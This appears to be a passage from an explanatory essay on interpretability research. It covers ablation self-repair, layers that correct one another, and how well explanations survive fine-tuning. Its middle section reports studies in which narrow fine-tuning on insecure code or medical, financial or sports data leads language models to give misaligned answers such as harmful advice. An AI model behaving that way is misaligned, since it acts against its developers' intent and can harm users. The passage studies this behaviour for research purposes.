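If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02, then ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that such changes in the divisor may account for 30% of self-repair. The change also depends on the method of ablation. For one head they examined, the divisor shrank for 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and for every token when they replaced it with zeros.

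Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it does. In their account, the components that seem to take over were already opposing the ablated component, and the ablation only releases them. They tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They varied the strength of the core's signal, λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (its value for a statement with the opposite answer). They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct verdict, E:

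E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the core's signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on that signal. Of the 81 components, 68 followed a line with a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so they supported the verdict more as the core's signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues, who call these 52 components counterweights, fitted the lines at three signal strengths and predicted E at two others, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

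This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. Suppose a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −3, so that it contributes −2 in the intact network. If an ablation moves the core's signal to 0 on one text, the counterweight's contribution rises by 3. If the same ablation moves the signal to −0.5 on another text, it rises by 4.5. The compensation looks erratic even though the rule is the same, because ordinary ablations do not control the signal's resulting value.

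The researchers' evidence covers a narrower range than their claim. They chose the 81 components because these promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, and they tested them on only one kind of question. The lines also fail outside the signal's natural range, just as the community matrix holds only for small disturbances. The change in the divisor explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure was 30%, but they ablated different kinds of component on different text.

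Layers may also oppose one another without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what successive layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for additions in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, it averaged about −0.2 for neighbouring layers, so on average each layer partly undid what the previous one had added. An explanation that finds a feature in one layer's output may therefore describe something that the next layer removes.

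The pattern emerged gradually during training. It cannot explain every case of compensation, because it was absent from GPT-2, and researchers had earlier found backup heads in a small version of that model.

One response is to measure importance again after removing the main components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks components by how much their ablation effect grows once the main ones are gone. The method recovered the known backup heads in a well-studied circuit, and the researchers also applied it to eight models outside the GPT-2 family. They argue that measuring single components in an intact network may not distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Similarly, Menge's whelks noticeably affected the mussels only where starfish were absent.

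Removing components in combination soon takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A computer can test all the pairs on a set of texts, but not every possible group of heads.

### Fine-tuning that changes unrelated answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code also led it to give misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. Misaligned answers are ones that conflict with what the developers intended, such as harmful advice. Someone who expected the training to affect only the model's code would not have predicted this change.

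Later work found the same effect with other narrow training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 questions outside its training subject. The researchers also took pairs of fixed answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and measured how much fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one.

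| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Mean shift on 50 pairs | Mean shift on 10 further pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 360 of 1,344 (26.8%) | 0.448 | 0.290 |
| Financial | 464 of 1,344 (34.5%) | 0.470 | 0.296 |
| Sports | 367 of 1,344 (27.3%) | 0.412 | 0.290 |

The fixed answers came from the medical model, but the other two models shifted towards them by about as much as it did. This suggests that different narrow training data can move a model in a similar direction, as we would expect if the three models shared a mechanism. They may not share one, though, because different circuits could produce similar behaviour.

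The effect does not appear every time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who tried to reproduce it in 12 models with publicly available weights. Only two, among the largest, became misaligned consistently across training runs with different random choices. The paper also cites Tice and colleagues, who found the effect in all four versions of a model, each trained on different data before fine-tuning.

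*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few aligned examples seemed to erase it quickly. After the researchers removed a superficial difference between the sets of examples while keeping their meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The models' internal representations drifted back and forth throughout training, whether the answers were getting better or worse. A researcher who saw only the quick recovery might have wrongly concluded that the problem was easy to fix.

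Attempts to prevent the effect have also had unexpected results. According to the paper on persona subspaces, Dubiński and colleagues found that three methods used in practice made misalignment less frequent, but it still appeared in response to particular prompts, some of them harmless. Wichers and colleagues changed the training prompts to stop models from acquiring other unwanted behaviours. Two of the six models became more willing to produce the unwanted behaviour when a user asked for it directly.

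### Whether explanations survive fine-tuning

Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning largely reuses a network's existing mechanisms, so an explanation of the original network may still be useful afterwards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites several studies that reached this conclusion and reports consistent findings. It examined fine-tuned models using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, because earlier work had found that such autoencoders transfer well to models trained to follow instructions. The 2026 paper on persona subspaces argues that emergent misalignment draws on directions that the model already uses to represent characters.

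In one case, Engels and colleagues reproduced much of a fine-tuned model's behaviour by adding a steering vector, one fixed list of numbers, to the activations of a single layer of a model. Fine-tuning of this kind acts more like an adjustment on top of the existing circuits than a change to them.

Fine-tuning can also change features unrelated to the task. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used autoencoders trained before fine-tuning to measure its effects across several tasks. Fine-tuning mostly preserved the overall geometry of the activations but switched some features on or off. Features related to computer code changed on every task, including those that involved no programming. A developer who checked only the features relevant to the new task would have missed these changes.

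A fixed autoencoder can track changes in the features it already contains but may miss new ones. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues proposed continuing to train the autoencoder on the fine-tuned model's activations, then looking for the features that have changed most.

Explanations made before fine-tuning are less useful for predicting which components will matter afterwards. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on four tasks and used the resulting circuits as the correct answers. It then tested several methods of predicting which components those circuits would contain. Methods that examined the original model stayed too close to its initial state to anticipate how the circuits would shift. A new method, designed to predict the changes, came closer to the final circuits. The test measures agreement with circuits the researchers extracted, so any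 weakness in circuit discovery would affect both the standard and the predictions.

These results are compatible. Fine-tuning may leave most of a network's features intact but change how strongly they activate or which ones drive an answer. A prediction of the network's behaviour based on a feature's label could then be wrong even if the label is still accurate.

### Complete access and the comparison with ecology

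Researchers have more complete access to neural networks than ecologists have ever had to a lake or an island. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know a network's causal structure with complete certainty, down to individual weights. Yodzis, by contrast, had to draw plausible strengths at random for the links in his food web. Researchers can also read every variable in a network at once and carry out long chains of interventions quickly. They can run the same text through the same network with and without an ablation, so weather, missing records and differences between sites don't affect the comparison.

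Researchers can repeat fine-tuning from a saved copy of the original model, but they cannot repeat the 1935 release of cane toads in Queensland because the toads are already there. Schreiber and Goldstein's repeated training runs showed that a single run could give a misleading result.

Full access to a network does not explain how it works, however. McGrath and colleagues add that a network has an enormous number of weights with no obvious meaning, and that researchers have not settled which groups of them to treat as units. Someone who reads every weight still has to choose what to leave out of an explanation. People may also use a deployed model on inputs that nobody thought to try. Friedman and colleagues had full access to their networks, and the simplified versions looked accurate until the researchers tested them on unfamiliar sequences.

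Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the study of neighbouring layers, compares neural networks to ecosystems in the post *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023). He argues that both, like markets and cultures, are complex adaptive systems, in which straightforward attempts at control have unintended consequences. One of his examples is a predator introduced to control an invasive species, which then disrupts the ecosystem. He concedes that individual neurons, unlike animals, are not adaptive agents, but considers this only a partial difference because larger groups of neurons might behave adaptively. GPT-4 generated the post's examples of complex systems, which illustrate the argument but do not test it.

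*May's Complexity-Stability Hypothesis in Neural Networks* (2026), a project page for work in progress, examines whether training gives neural networks a structure like the one that helps keep ecosystems stable. The ecologist Robert May predicted that sufficiently complex systems of random interactions would be unstable. Real ecosystems avoid this instability partly because their interactions are not random, with many weak links and a few strong ones. If trained networks have a similar structure, ecologists' methods for predicting the response to a disturbance might also work on them.

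A commenter on Steinhardt's post rejected its core claims. The commenter called the argument partly circular, because people tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, and so hard to control. The post mentions the US government as a case where dividing a system into separate parts failed to prevent problems, but the commenter objected that the post never considers whether there would have been more problems without the division. The commenter also objected that most of the examples involve a single attempt at control, while people who try repeatedly can learn from each result.

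The last objection is stronger for neural networks than for ecosystems, because researchers can restore the original network after a failed experiment and try something else, whereas the tamarisk beetles kept spreading after the US government revoked the permits. But repeated attempts help only if researchers notice that the earlier ones failed, and they have no sign that a circuit or feature label needs correcting when it fits all the familiar inputs.
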